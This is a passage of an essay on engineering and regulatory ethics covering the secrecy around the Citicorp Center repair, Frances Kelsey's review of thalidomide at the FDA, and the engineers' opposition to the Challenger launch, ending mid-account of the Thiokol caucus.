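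Kremer's charge that LeMessurier was irresponsible even to think of suicide that July is weaker. LeMessurier was frightened, and he did nothing wrong by considering suicide and rejecting it. Kremer's other charges don't depend on this one.

Engineers learn a good deal from each other's failures, and the silence about Citicorp kept them from learning from it for seventeen years. It is hard to know how much harm that did. ENR's reviewer sees a parallel with the Hyatt Regency walkways in Kansas City, which fell in 1981 after a changed steel drawing did not get the thorough review it needed from a structural engineer. But nobody can show that a 1979 article about Citicorp's bolts would have made anyone in Kansas City look again.

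### The ethics board's ruling

In 1998 NSPE's ethics board ruled on a situation much like LeMessurier's in Case 98-9. According to Kremer, a 1996 cover story in ASCE's magazine *Civil Engineering* helped prompt the ruling, and Goldstein, whose office had approved the bolts, co-wrote the story. NSPE's *Citicorp Center Lessons* (2026) describes the case as hypothetical, "not a direct account" of the tower.

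In the case, Engineer A finds that an omission in his calculations could bring down an occupied building in severe but not unusual winds, and that the collapse could topple other buildings in turn. He promptly tells the architect and the client. They and the city engineer, Engineer B, agree on a system for monitoring storms, a plan for evacuating the neighborhood and repairs that will take several months. The client and the architect want to keep all this secret and have the work done in the evenings. Engineer B thinks the office workers have a right to know, but the client and the architect answer that a public panic would be worse.

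The Board called Engineer A's prompt report and his repair design "ethical and commendable", but decided that both engineers had acted unethically by keeping the danger secret. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim, but did not think this justified withholding the facts for months while thousands of people were in danger with only "an untested evacuation plan" to protect them. In its view, Engineer A should have told the client that he would have to inform the authorities unless the client and the architect immediately made a plan to do so. The Board thought they could have done this without causing a panic if they had used legal advice and a public relations firm.

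NSPE's Board also considered the objection that the city engineer was an authority and already knew. It answered that the danger was so great that both men should have pressed for public protection and gone to higher officials.

The Board's conclusion in Case 98-9 is easier to accept than its argument. The Board relied on the rule about engineers whose judgment has been overruled, and its closing passage repeats almost word for word its passage about the apartment building in Case 89-7. In that earlier case, the engineer told no third party and the owner planned no repairs. In Case 98-9, the client agreed to the whole repair, and nothing in the facts suggests that Engineer A wanted to warn the public and was overruled. The Board also did not explain what the office workers should have been told or what they could have done about it.

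LeMessurier defended the deception in his 1995 lecture at MIT. He admitted that "we had to cook up a line of bull" but called such white lies "entirely moral", since the public did not need to be terrorized. His argument has some merit. Nobody in the tower was in danger on a calm day, hurricanes usually give warning, and the city could clear the streets if necessary. A secretary who learned the truth on 9 August would have been afraid for two months.

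But she would also have been able to ask to work somewhere else until October. Robertson worried most about a tornado, and forecasts would have been much less help with one. The plan also depended on moving the occupants of 156 blocks at short notice, and they had never heard of it. The bank and the engineer judged that the public could not bear the news. They may have been sincere, but they were poorly placed to judge, because the bank had a new headquarters to protect and the engineer's reputation depended on it.

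Fear of panic is a reason to say nothing, but it is a much weaker reason to tell newspapers that there was no danger, and no reason to stay silent for seventeen years about a tower that was now safe. Kremer notes that NSPE's code also requires engineers to make public statements "only in an objective and truthful manner". The Board had no reason to apply that rule in Case 98-9, because its Engineer A never talks to the press. LeMessurier did talk to the press, so on this point his conduct was worse than that of the hypothetical engineer the Board censured.

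LeMessurier told the insurers, the architect, the bank and the city about the flaw within about ten days, but he never told the tenants, the neighbors or the congregation.

### What the private papers add

Morgenstern had read Project SERENE, but it remained confidential. Greenburg found the file among LeMessurier's papers at Harvard's Graduate School of Design, and Morgenstern gave Greenburg his interview notes. The reviewer for *Engineering News-Record* thinks the resulting book takes away some, but not all, of the credit LeMessurier gets for confessing. The book's most controversial material concerns LeMessurier's part in hiding the reason for the repairs from the public and the magazine.

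In the book, LeMessurier's confession is also narrower. He admitted "only to not providing sufficient oversight to his personnel", as the reviewer quotes it, and said he never knew who had done the calculations for the switch to bolts. It's odd that he never found out, since he invented the braces and wrote thirty pages on what had gone wrong with them. The reviewer thinks the organization of the work was as much to blame as any person. Cambridge, the New York partners, the steel erector and the main contractor each handled a piece of a very unusual design, and nobody made sure that the change to the joints got back to LeMessurier.

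ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025) describes LeMessurier as disclosing the flaw while also "being complicit in keeping the danger publicly quiet". One review excerpted in Book Marks' *The Great Miscalculation* calls the stance of Greenburg's book adversarial and objects to a closing sentence about LeMessurier's "willingness to risk all". The reviewer prefers to read it as a praiseworthy story of people and organizations who dealt with a crisis responsibly and without rancor. That is a fair description of August 1978, but it omits the bolted joints and the fact that the public wasn't told of the danger.

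The book also helps with the old question of which student prompted the events. For years the usual answer was Diane Hartley, who was writing her undergraduate engineering thesis on Citicorp Center at Princeton in 1978. 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity* tells how, in the 1990s, she watched a BBC program about the crisis and turned out to be the student in the story. Yet she had never spoken to LeMessurier, only to one of his junior staff.

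Lee DeCarolis, then a first-year architecture student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, has since come forward as the young man LeMessurier remembered. His question came out of a class on the basics of structural engineering. According to Marani, Greenburg's book says the two students raised questions independently, Hartley with the firm and DeCarolis with LeMessurier. Neither exactly matches the male engineering student LeMessurier recalled, since Hartley is a woman and DeCarolis was studying architecture. NSPE still leaves open whether there was one student or two.

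The evidence makes more sense if there were two callers. In LeMessurier's story, the student asked only about the columns, and LeMessurier brought up quartering winds himself. Hartley is the student people connect with a question about those winds, and ENR's reviewer credits her with finally alerting LeMessurier. If she did, her question must have reached him through someone in his firm, which his story does not mention.

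### Did the tower need the repair?

Everyone in the argument so far, including Kremer, assumes that the tower was in danger. Park and colleagues tested part of that assumption. The results of the original wind-tunnel tests had remained private, so they used data Tokyo Polytechnic University published for a square model tower five times as tall as it was wide. Pressure sensors on the model took 1,000 readings a second for thirty seconds, with the wind striking first a face and then a corner.

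The researchers then built a computer model of a frame like Citicorp's, with the same six tiers of chevron braces and a leg under the middle of each side. They lacked complete blueprints, so they chose their own sizes for the steel members, first from a modern standard and then by adjusting them to the wind-tunnel pressures. They applied a wind of 100 miles per hour at roof level, together with the weight of the building and its contents, and calculated the share of each member's capacity in use at every instant, with 1 as the limit.

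| Peak effect | Face wind | Corner wind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment along the wind (billion newton-meters) | 5.35 | 4.31 | −19% |
| Overturning moment across the wind (billion newton-meters) | 6.01 | 2.90 | −52% |
| Force in the most heavily loaded leg (million newtons) | 104 | 74 | −29% |
| Share of capacity used in the most heavily loaded brace | 0.82 | 0.61 | −25% |

An overturning moment is the turning effect that tends to tip a building over. The corner wind was the milder one by every measure in the table, although LeMessurier had calculated that it increased the force in half of the braces by 40%.

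NIST's *Blown Away*, a plain-language account by Dat Duthinh, one of the researchers, explains the main reason. When wind hits a flat face, swirls of air break away from the building and make it sway at right angles to the wind. In the team's data, this sway produced a larger overturning moment than the direct push of the wind. Under a corner wind, the sway was about half as strong. The simple geometry behind the 40% figure treats the wind as a steady push and leaves out the sway.

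In a later article, Duthinh suggested how LeMessurier had gone wrong. By then he had seen the 1975 report on the original wind-tunnel tests. It gave overturning moments about each of the tower's two axes, and a corner wind produced moments of roughly the same size as winds on each face separately. A designer who adds the two together finds that the force doubles in some braces and vanishes in others. LeMessurier drew a sketch of this kind in his 1995 lecture. (A doubling is more than the 40% he gave Morgenstern, but he also said that Davenport had warned him the real figure could be higher.)

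The sum is right only if both loads peak at the same moment. Wind is irregular, so they don't. In the 2019 results for face winds, the combined moment would have been about 8.05 billion newton-meters if the peaks along and across the wind had coincided, but the largest combined moment at any instant was 6.58 billion.

Duthinh says only that the designer "appears to have" added the loads in this way, which he finds surprising. LeMessurier had consulted Davenport, who had published a method for dealing with random gusts in 1964. Morgenstern also reports that Davenport's laboratory calculated the forces on each structural member from its own tapes in July 1978. Duthinh thinks the computers of the day could not track the stress in every member from moment to moment, so the laboratory must have used a shortcut, and nobody has published a description of it.

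LeMessurier's way of adding the wind loads is not obviously naive, either. Duthinh notes that the 2016 US standard for building loads tells designers to apply simultaneous wind loads at 75% of their separate values. In a brace where the two effects add up fully, that makes 150% of the load from one face, slightly more than LeMessurier's 140%. A good wind-tunnel analysis can improve on this simplified rule, but an engineer who relied on the rule today would share his worry about the braces.

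The 2019 study also has limits, most of which Park and colleagues acknowledge. The Tokyo model stood alone in open terrain, while Citicorp Center has tall neighbors that interfere with the wind, and the researchers could not determine how this affected their conclusion. Duthinh later found some reassurance in LeMessurier's lecture, where LeMessurier said that the original tests included the buildings within 2,000 feet and also showed higher overturning moments in face winds. The Tokyo model also left out the wedge-shaped top, though the researchers didn't expect this to change the comparison.

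A larger limitation is that they compared two wind directions but did not test the joints that worried LeMessurier. Their load case combined the wind with a generous allowance for the building's weight, which is a severe test for a brace that wind and weight are both compressing. The bolts were in danger when the wind instead put a brace in tension. The comparison of directions should still apply to the bolts, because a weaker wind effect also pulls less. But it does not show whether those bolts were strong enough for any wind.

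According to NIST's account, Duthinh concluded that if the designers had made the building safe for face winds, it would also have been safe for quartering winds, with bolts or welds, and the strengthening would have been unnecessary. By LeMessurier's account, they had not met that condition, because his New York team's mistake over the building's weight had left the joints with too few bolts even for a face wind. Duthinh calls the doubling the major reason for the repair "but not the only" one.

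So the tower may have needed reinforcement even if corner winds were harmless, though probably less urgently. Kremer reports that Robertson's office, in contrast to NIST, wrote a letter in 1995 implying that the problems had been worse than LeMessurier acknowledged. Another reason the famous odds of one in sixteen are uncertain is that, as Park and colleagues point out, even modestly reliable statistics on hurricane winds did not exist when LeMessurier designed the tower. The odds could have been better or worse than he thought.

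Disclosing the flaw was not a mistake, even if the repair was unnecessary. In July 1978 LeMessurier had his own calculations, wind-tunnel forces from a leading laboratory, and joints that clearly fell short of the usual safety margin. Robertson had taken the warning seriously, and hurricane season had begun. A one-in-sixteen chance each year of losing a $175 million building is an expected loss of about $11 million a year, before counting any lives, and the repair cost between $4 million and a little over $8 million. If LeMessurier had thought his figures had only a 50% chance of being right, it would still have been reckless to spend the autumn refining them before acting.

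The claim that LeMessurier saved thousands of lives would have to be dropped, though it was never certain, since no great storm arrived. The case against the secrecy would get stronger. Because Project SERENE and the wind-tunnel report stayed private, other engineers could not check the reasoning behind such a famous repair, and forty years later NIST had to study it with measurements from a different building. Greenburg has now located the SERENE file, but he told ENR that he was more interested in the people than in the engineering details.

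## How did Frances Kelsey keep thalidomide off the American market?

Unlike LeMessurier, who had calculated a danger and had to decide whom to tell, Frances Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide harmed unborn children until its German maker withdrew it. For more than fourteen months, she had only an application that failed to show the drug was safe. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, Kelsey tells the story modestly and shares the credit. The FDA's history office assembled the text from interviews and talks she gave between 1974 and 1993, long after the events, and some of her dates are vague.

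### Sixty days

According to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, an essay by a former FDA employee, Congress first gave the FDA authority to approve drugs in 1938, after a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. From then on a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. The company sent the FDA a new drug application in three parts, which covered the drug's chemistry and manufacture, tests on animals, and reports from doctors who had tried the drug on patients.

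The FDA then had sixty days to object. If it didn't, even through oversight, approval was automatic and the company could start selling the drug. Kelsey recalled the fear that somebody would be "asleep at the switch", which she understood had happened once, and said that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day.

Besides approving or rejecting a drug, reviewers could declare its application incomplete and list the deficiencies, which restarted the review clock. According to *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, a Scientific American podcast episode, Kelsey learned this from her friend Barbara Moulton, an FDA whistleblower who had testified before the Senate just before Kelsey joined the agency. Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a history of thalidomide in America, says in the episode that Moulton described it as an option "no one tells you about".

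Kelsey makes it sound much more ordinary. She says that the FDA's chemists taught the medical officers how to write these letters, that the letters had to be specific, and that it wasn't "sporting" to save an objection for the last day. Both accounts could be right. Kelsey was new and facing one of her first deadlines, and a friend may have told her what her colleagues would soon have told her anyway. But if the letters were routine, Moulton's advice mattered less than the podcast suggests.

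The podcast and Kelsey's own account also differ on the burden of proof. According to the podcast, she could deny the application only by proving that the drug was unsafe. In her account, the company had to show that it was safe, and a gap in any one of the three parts was enough to hold up the application. In practice, she could keep the drug off sale from her desk by pointing out what was missing, but the FDA still had to identify the gaps in writing before each deadline.

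### Three reviewers

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati wanted to sell thalidomide in the US as a sedative called Kevadon. According to Warsh's *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science* (2018), Merrell applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960 and had five tons of the drug in American warehouses. West Germans had been buying it without a prescription since 1957, and the FDA considered the application routine.

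Kelsey had started work on 1 August and thought the thalidomide application was the second she received. Her supervisors chose it because she was "pretty green" and a sleeping pill looked easy. But she had trained in pharmacology and medicine, worked for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and treated patients in rural South Dakota. The FDA had only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them half-time, because most doctors could earn far more elsewhere.

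Two other people reviewed the application with her. Lee Geismar, the chemist, had trained in Germany and found mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German originals. By January 1961, Merrell had still not settled her questions about the drug's chemistry. Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, reviewed the animal tests, which looked good because animals could swallow large doses without harm. But animals absorbed thalidomide very poorly, so he pointed out that its safety might depend on how much got into the body.

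Kelsey reviewed the evidence from patients, which she remembered as about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. She thought this evidence was much too weak to support Merrell's glowing claims. She later suspected that the company had put together a poor application because the drug was already selling well in Europe and approval seemed certain.

The three worked in separate departments, and Oyama was in another building. Kelsey said they were "not much of a team" in those days, though WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) calls them a team that she led. Each found problems independently, and any one of them could have held up the drug. Kelsey became associated with the decision partly because, as medical officer, she signed the letters to companies.

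Kelsey sent the first letter on 10 November 1960, 59 days after 12 September. According to Scientific American, she told Merrell that the animal and human studies were incomplete and that the company had not examined long-term safety.

### Merrell's man in Washington

Joseph Murray, a bacteriologist, handled the application for Merrell. He phoned Kelsey before the letter reached him and again the next day, distressed by what it said. In mid-December he and a colleague brought new data to Washington, but it did not convince her. In January 1961 he complained to her superiors and, Warsh says on the podcast, suggested they find a different reviewer.

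Kelsey's superiors kept her on the case. Her supervisor, Ralph Smith, was a pharmacologist and had recruited her. If he had moved the application to a more accommodating reviewer, as Murray wanted, she could have done little to stop him.

The pressure continued into the summer. In a 1962 *Life* interview that Warsh quotes, Kelsey said that Merrell's people had telephoned as often as three times a week and had also gone to see her superiors. She said most of what they called her was unprintable. In her later reflections she was kinder to them. She thought Murray must have been under orders to get the drug approved quickly, and that companies often believed in their products.

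At the time, though, she had complained to FDA officials. People later claimed that someone had told her to get out of the kitchen if she couldn't stand the heat. She did not remember this, but did remember hearing that pressure went with the job. In her memo, she argued that a reviewer who couldn't stand it might give in instead of quitting, so the agency ought to do something about companies that pushed too hard. She later joked that "an experienced bureaucrat would not write that kind of memo." But her argument was good, because patients would have suffered if a reviewer gave in, and the FDA might never have known that the reviewer had done so.

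### A letter from Scotland

Kelsey learned by chance of the first evidence that thalidomide could harm people. Leslie Florence, a doctor in Scotland, had written to the *British Medical Journal* about four patients who took the drug every night for more than a year. They had cold extremities, leg cramps, and numbness or burning in their feet and later their hands, and they improved markedly when they stopped taking it. The journal published his letter on 31 December 1960, but a mail strike kept Kelsey from seeing it until late January or early February.

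The symptoms pointed to peripheral neuritis, or nerve damage, an unexpected side effect for a sleeping pill. Murray had phoned repeatedly that February without mentioning the letter. When he called on 23 February, Kelsey waited to see whether he would bring it up. He didn't, so she asked, and he admitted he had seen it. He made it sound recent and unimportant, though a week earlier he had written urgently to Distillers, the British distributor, about it.

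Merrell sent Murray to Europe. He came back saying that the side effect was not very serious and might be due to poor diet or a lack of vitamins. Kelsey never saw this theory in print. The FDA asked Merrell to question the American doctors who had given the drug to patients for long periods, and a few of the doctors had seen nerve damage too.

In April the company also argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because nobody could commit suicide with it. Kelsey granted that this had "a grain of truth", but did not think it outweighed what was unknown about the drug. On 25 May 1961 she wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly. Murray thought the letter slightly libelous. The FDA later investigated whether Merrell had been negligent and, as far as Kelsey could recall, could not establish anything.

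Kelsey also explained why she wanted to settle such questions before approval. Withdrawing an approved drug was "quite a tedious procedure", so a side effect discovered the day after approval was a much bigger problem than one discovered the day before.

### The question about pregnancy

The dispute about nerves led Kelsey to ask her most famous question, which was what nine months of thalidomide might do to a fetus if three or four months could damage an adult's nerves. Doctors had recently learned that newborns' bodies could not handle some drugs as well as adults' could. The antibiotic chloramphenicol had proved particularly toxic to very small babies, and some hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinized baby girls. Several of Kelsey's colleagues were working on the subject, including the pediatricians John Nestor and Irvin Kerlan, and she had once studied the effects of quinine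 on embryos.

Merrell knew of no problems with the drug in pregnancy, but its only study was of women who took it late in pregnancy to be more comfortable, and it was unwilling to do another. It offered instead to warn on the label that pregnant women should not take the drug because nobody knew its effects.

In early September 1961 the company brought its clinical investigators to a conference with the FDA. Kelsey found such meetings an ordeal because companies invited people who would take their side. By her account, the criticism of the FDA stopped when somebody asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because the people in the room realized they had no data. Murray said so many people had taken the drug that any problems would have shown up by then.

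That sounded reasonable, but Europeans were taking the same false reassurance from America. Kelsey writes that a German researcher, H. Weicker, asked US medical centers whether they had seen more babies with malformed limbs. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell had its headquarters, reported any. A letter from the German manufacturer had led Weicker to believe that Americans could already buy the drug. He reasoned that if thalidomide were the cause, there would be cases all over the country, so he discounted the Cincinnati reports.

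Kelsey admits that the nerve damage worried her more than the pregnancy question, and that she was not thinking of missing arms and legs. Late that September Murray phoned again, hoping to print brochures in October and have the drug on sale for Christmas, when sedatives sold best. She told him she was still concerned about both nerve damage and use in pregnancy.

On 30 November 1961 he called to say that the German manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal, was withdrawing thalidomide because of reports that it caused birth defects. Kelsey was "very surprised".

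The table below lists four things that other people knew well before Kelsey did. Most of the dates come from Scientific American, and the last column comes largely from Kelsey.

| When | What others knew | When Kelsey learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| February 1959 | Florence had told Distillers that thalidomide might be damaging his patients' nerves | Only after she read his letter in early 1961 |
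| August 1960 | Distillers had put a warning about nerve damage on its label | Months after the application reached her |
| Summer 1961 | Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician, and Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of an affected baby, were finding many babies in Germany with malformed limbs, though they did not yet know why | After the German withdrawal |
| 1961 | Merrell had sent the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors | April 1962 |

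Merrell did not withdraw its application at once. Murray said he hoped the link was a coincidence, and the company sent someone to Germany to find out more. It formally withdrew the application on 8 March 1962, and Kelsey knew of no evidence that the FDA had asked it to. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that in Canada, where Merrell had been selling thalidomide for almost a year, the government had to ask the company to withdraw the drug.

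### Would the FDA have approved it eventually?

The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the news came from Germany. In an opinion piece for *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Hooper and Henderson (2024) call the common claim that the agency rejected the drug a myth. They see no reason to think the FDA wouldn't have approved it in the end.

Kelsey's account gives them some support. Merrell had agreed to put both warnings on the label, and the FDA had accepted a similar disclaimer about pregnancy for other drugs. She says only that, "for one reason or another", the company never quite satisfied the reviewers. It sounds as if the two sides were working toward a label, and the FDA might have approved the drug in 1962 if no reports of harm had come from Europe.

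A label would have protected some women, but the drug can do its damage early in pregnancy, when a woman may not know she is pregnant. Kelsey was also lucky that the Germans found the cause when they did, since they might have taken another year. That means she deserves less credit for foresight, but it doesn't weaken the case for what she did. She could see that evidence was missing, even though she couldn't know what it would reveal or when. Waiting for it did patients little harm, since they already had other sleeping pills.

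### A heroine and her agency

On 15 July 1962 a front-page headline in *The Washington Post* called Kelsey the "heroine" of the FDA. Morton Mintz, who wrote the article, later explained in *Nieman Reports* how he got the assignment. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to strengthen the drug laws, and a few weeks earlier his opponents had gutted his bill at a meeting he had not known about. One of his aides tipped off another reporter at the *Post*, and an editor gave the story to Mintz, who had never written about drugs but had "a capacity for outrage".

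Mintz's article was more careful than the legend that grew out of it. He wrote that this was not a story of "inspired prophesies" or "dramatic research breakthroughs", and said Kelsey had refused to let anyone hurry her into approving a drug whose safety she thought unproved. But he credited one stubborn government doctor with preventing the tragedy, and newspapers across the country copied him.

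Kefauver's staff suggested Kelsey for a presidential medal, although the White House had already announced that year's winners. President Kennedy presented it in August, and Scientific American reports that Moulton attended because Kelsey wanted her there. Kelsey felt she was accepting it on behalf of many federal workers. "This was really a team effort," she said, and she supposed one person had to be singled out.

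The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives this point more weight in *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of FDA drug regulation. According to Warsh's summary, Kelsey belonged to a team that was applying new professional standards to drug applications, and the story of a woman alone against a powerful company leaves the team out. An article in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review scholarship, adds that Carpenter thinks the agency as a whole shared her rigor and tenacity.

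Carpenter is also skeptical about the publicity. Asterisk quotes him calling Kelsey's public triumph "a carefully timed leak" meant to influence a pending law. On this view, the FDA and its allies in Congress, who had been working for stronger legislation, used the crisis and shaped how the public saw it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he still calls her refusal "the most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation.

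His reading fits most of the evidence. Geismar and Oyama found deficiencies themselves, Kelsey's colleagues were already asking what drugs did to babies, and her superiors did not give in to Murray. It also fits Kelsey's memory better than the tip to the *Post* does. Mintz recalled hearing that she had fought hard within the FDA, but she describes a struggle with Merrell and mentions no superior who wanted to approve the drug.

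But an agency with good standards still needs people to apply them. Before Kelsey arrived, reviewers had often gone to expensive restaurants with company representatives, and Warsh says on the podcast that Murray had been on friendly terms with other FDA staff, who passed nearly everything. Kelsey wasn't impressed by the studies that companies usually sent in. Another medical officer could have read the same thirty testimonials in September 1960 and let the deadline pass. We can't know what a different reviewer would have done, so how much to credit her and how much the agency is a matter of judgment. It seems safest to say that the FDA had designed the job properly and that she did it when not everyone there did.

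Carpenter also wondered whether a man would have become as famous. Warsh thinks not, and connects this with the Cold War, when Americans feared that radioactive fallout from bomb tests would deform unborn children, and women worried about it more than men. Warsh read 122 of the letters that Kelsey received in July and August 1962, and women had written 71% of them. Vanderbes's book celebrates Moulton and the heart specialist Helen Taussig alongside Kelsey, according to Harvard Public Health.

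### The pills already in America

Kelsey kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, but Merrell had already given it to doctors. The law let companies send out unapproved drugs for testing, and Merrell used this to advertise thalidomide. Its salesmen told doctors that approval was coming soon and that they need not worry much about keeping records. According to Nieman Reports, a Senate hearing that August revealed that the company had given away 2.5 million pills. More than 1,200 doctors received them and passed them on to thousands of patients, many of whom did not know the drug was experimental.

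Kelsey had asked Merrell for a list of its investigators and received thirty or forty names. When the FDA later wrote to Merrell asking it to check for nerve damage, the letter covered only doctors whose patients had taken the drug for about four months or longer. This gave the company an excuse not to mention the other doctors.

The warning therefore reached doctors very slowly. In early December 1961 Merrell wrote to the 37 doctors named in its application. It wrote to the others only in February or March 1962 (Kelsey gives both dates). Until then, the FDA assumed the company had told everyone. Kelsey explains that the drug was officially still under test and the agency believed Merrell had it "well under control".

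This is the weakest part of the FDA's record, and of Kelsey's. Merrell had already kept quiet about the nerve damage, and Kelsey had criticized the company for it in writing. Yet for more than three months the agency trusted Merrell to know where the pills were and to warn the doctors who had them. The FDA knew little about drug trials beyond what companies chose to submit, and Kelsey had other applications to review, but the agency could easily have asked for the full list in December.

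Taussig's evidence changed the FDA's mind. A former student had told her about the German babies, and she spent about six weeks in Germany talking to doctors, parents and manufacturers. On 6 April 1962 Kelsey and Nestor drove to her home in Baltimore, where she showed them photographs and case histories. Five days later the FDA asked Merrell for the name of every doctor who had received the drug, and Merrell supplied the list by 25 April. Inspectors set out to visit all the doctors, collect the leftover pills and ask about pregnant patients. Merrell reported its own recall complete on 20 July, nearly three months after handing over the list.

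The public learned of the danger even later. *Time* had written about the drug in February and named its American brand, and *The New York Times* covered Taussig's findings on page 37 in April, but few readers seem to have noticed. Scientific American says the government issued no public warning until after the *Post* article. Sherri Chessen, who hosted a children's television program in Arizona, read about thalidomide in her local paper the day after the *Post* article appeared. She was pregnant and had been taking pills her husband had brought back from England. Her doctor sent Kelsey a telegram, and Kelsey replied that even one dose could cause severe damage but that larger amounts sometimes did little. Chessen could not get an abortion in Arizona and had one in Sweden.

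Nobody knows exactly how many American children thalidomide harmed. Kelsey reports that the FDA linked ten births to pills from Merrell's trials and at least seven to pills from overseas. Hooper and Henderson count twelve victims, while Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives the usual estimate of 17, compared with more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. The counts differ partly because some include pills bought abroad.

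All these figures are probably too low. Kelsey warned that doctors had handed out the pills casually, that some parents did not want publicity, and that nobody had counted the miscarriages and stillbirths, though she did not think many living children had been missed. Even if the true figures were several times higher, the gap with Europe would still be very large, which shows how much her refusal to approve the drug achieved. But it did not protect the American victims who got their pills from Merrell. According to Harvard Public Health, the US government has never compensated them.

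### The law that followed

Kefauver's bill now moved quickly through Congress. Both houses passed it unanimously, and it became law in October 1962 as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, without his proposals to lower drug prices.

The law now required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also stopped new drugs from going on sale just because the FDA had missed a deadline. Senator Jacob Javits of New York asked whether patients knew when they were taking experimental drugs, and Congress added a rule requiring doctors to get patients' consent.

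Hooper and Henderson object that proof of effectiveness has nothing to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sleeping pill, and that experts think the FDA would probably have approved it even under the new law. They are right about effectiveness, but the new rules on testing dealt directly with what Merrell had done. Under the 1963 regulations, a company had to send the FDA its chemistry, animal results and trial plans before giving a drug to any person. It also had to name its investigators and report severe side effects immediately.

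Kelsey became head of the branch that reviewed these plans, and later ran the office that inspected the doctors who carried out trials. She found that some of these doctors kept very poor records or falsified them. The new rules also did not stop companies from distributing unapproved drugs widely. A few years after thalidomide, she recalls, a chemical called DMSO (dimethyl sulfoxide) went out to many doctors for testing, and the FDA again learned the doctors' names only afterwards.

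## What happened to engineers who resisted and were overruled?

Kelsey could hold up a drug by withholding her approval, and LeMessurier's clients let him fix the tower. Some engineers gave warnings that were at least as sound, but the people they warned had the power to ignore them and did so. The best known are Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. On the night of 27 January 1986, they argued against launching *Challenger* in freezing weather. The shuttle took off the next morning and broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

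Most of what we know about that night comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission. It questioned the participants under oath within a few weeks, when their memories were fresh but their jobs and reputations were at risk. Boisjoly later wrote a longer and angrier account.

### A memo about rubber rings

Thiokol built each booster in segments, which crews stacked in Florida. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. When the rocket ignited, gas pressure had to push the first ring across its groove and into the gap. At the same time, the pressure bent the metal and widened the gap, so the second ring could lift off its seat. According to Thiokol's charts, the second ring was a reliable backup for the first 170 thousandths of a second, but had probably stopped working after 330 thousandths.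 If the first ring sealed late, the second might therefore fail to hold back the gas.

Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's experts on these seals, inspected the boosters from a flight in January 1985, the coldest launch up to then. He recalls in *Pre-Disaster Background* that hot gas had blown past the first ring at two joints and blackened long stretches of the grease behind it. He suspected the cold was the cause, and told the Commission that using a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

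On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, with a copy to McDonald, who ran the shuttle motor project. Ethics Alarms' *Ethics Hero Emeritus Roger Boisjoly* (2012) quotes his warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order" that would cost lives.

Thiokol had a task force working on the seals, and in August McDonald presented the issue at NASA headquarters. But he also explained why Thiokol was willing to keep flying, and Boisjoly told the Commission that one of the test results in the presentation had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. The following January, Boisjoly and McDonald opposed a launch in much colder weather than any before it.

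### Thirty minutes off the line

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, called the engineers together and phoned McDonald, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald asked for a recommended launch temperature and the reasons for it, and told Ebeling that this should be an engineering decision, not a program management one. He then got NASA to arrange a conference call between the Utah plant, the Kennedy Space Center and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters.

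The main call began at 8:45 that evening. The engineers had hurriedly prepared fourteen charts, some of them handwritten. Lund presented their recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature of the rings on the January 1985 flight. Thiokol predicted that the rings would be at 29°F the next morning.

The evidence was mixed, and the people who favored launching could point to several reassuring results. The last result in this table came up later that evening, when Thiokol's staff talked among themselves.

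| Evidence | Why it seemed reassuring | The engineers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flight in October 1985 with the rings at 75°F | Gas had got past the first ring in warm weather too, so cold might not be the cause | There was less soot than in January, and it was not as black |
| Ground firings with the rings at 47 to 52°F | No gas got past | Workers had repaired holes in the putty that shielded the rings before firing |
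| A bench test at 30°F | Nothing leaked | The ring sat in a solid block of metal, which did not bend open as a real joint did |
| Tests on rings with pieces cut out | They sealed even with cuts three times as deep as the January damage | The worry was whether a cold ring would seal in time, not how much of it would burn away |

These answers were good, but they mostly gave reasons to distrust reassuring data. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and that he had been trying to get better data since October.

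Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April. He later said people had taken the April remark out of context. McDonald remembered Marshall's resident manager in Florida saying that mornings would be in the fifties by about Thursday. The launch was set for Tuesday, so the delay might have been only two days.

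George Hardy, a senior engineering official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, said he couldn't recommend launching over his engineers' objections. At that point the engineers had won, and Hardy had acknowledged that their company could in practice stop the launch.

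Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, which turned into thirty. Boisjoly writes in *Telecon Meeting* that as soon as somebody muted the phone, Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said softly that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them, but stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot and told them not to ignore what the pictures showed, but they stared at him coldly.

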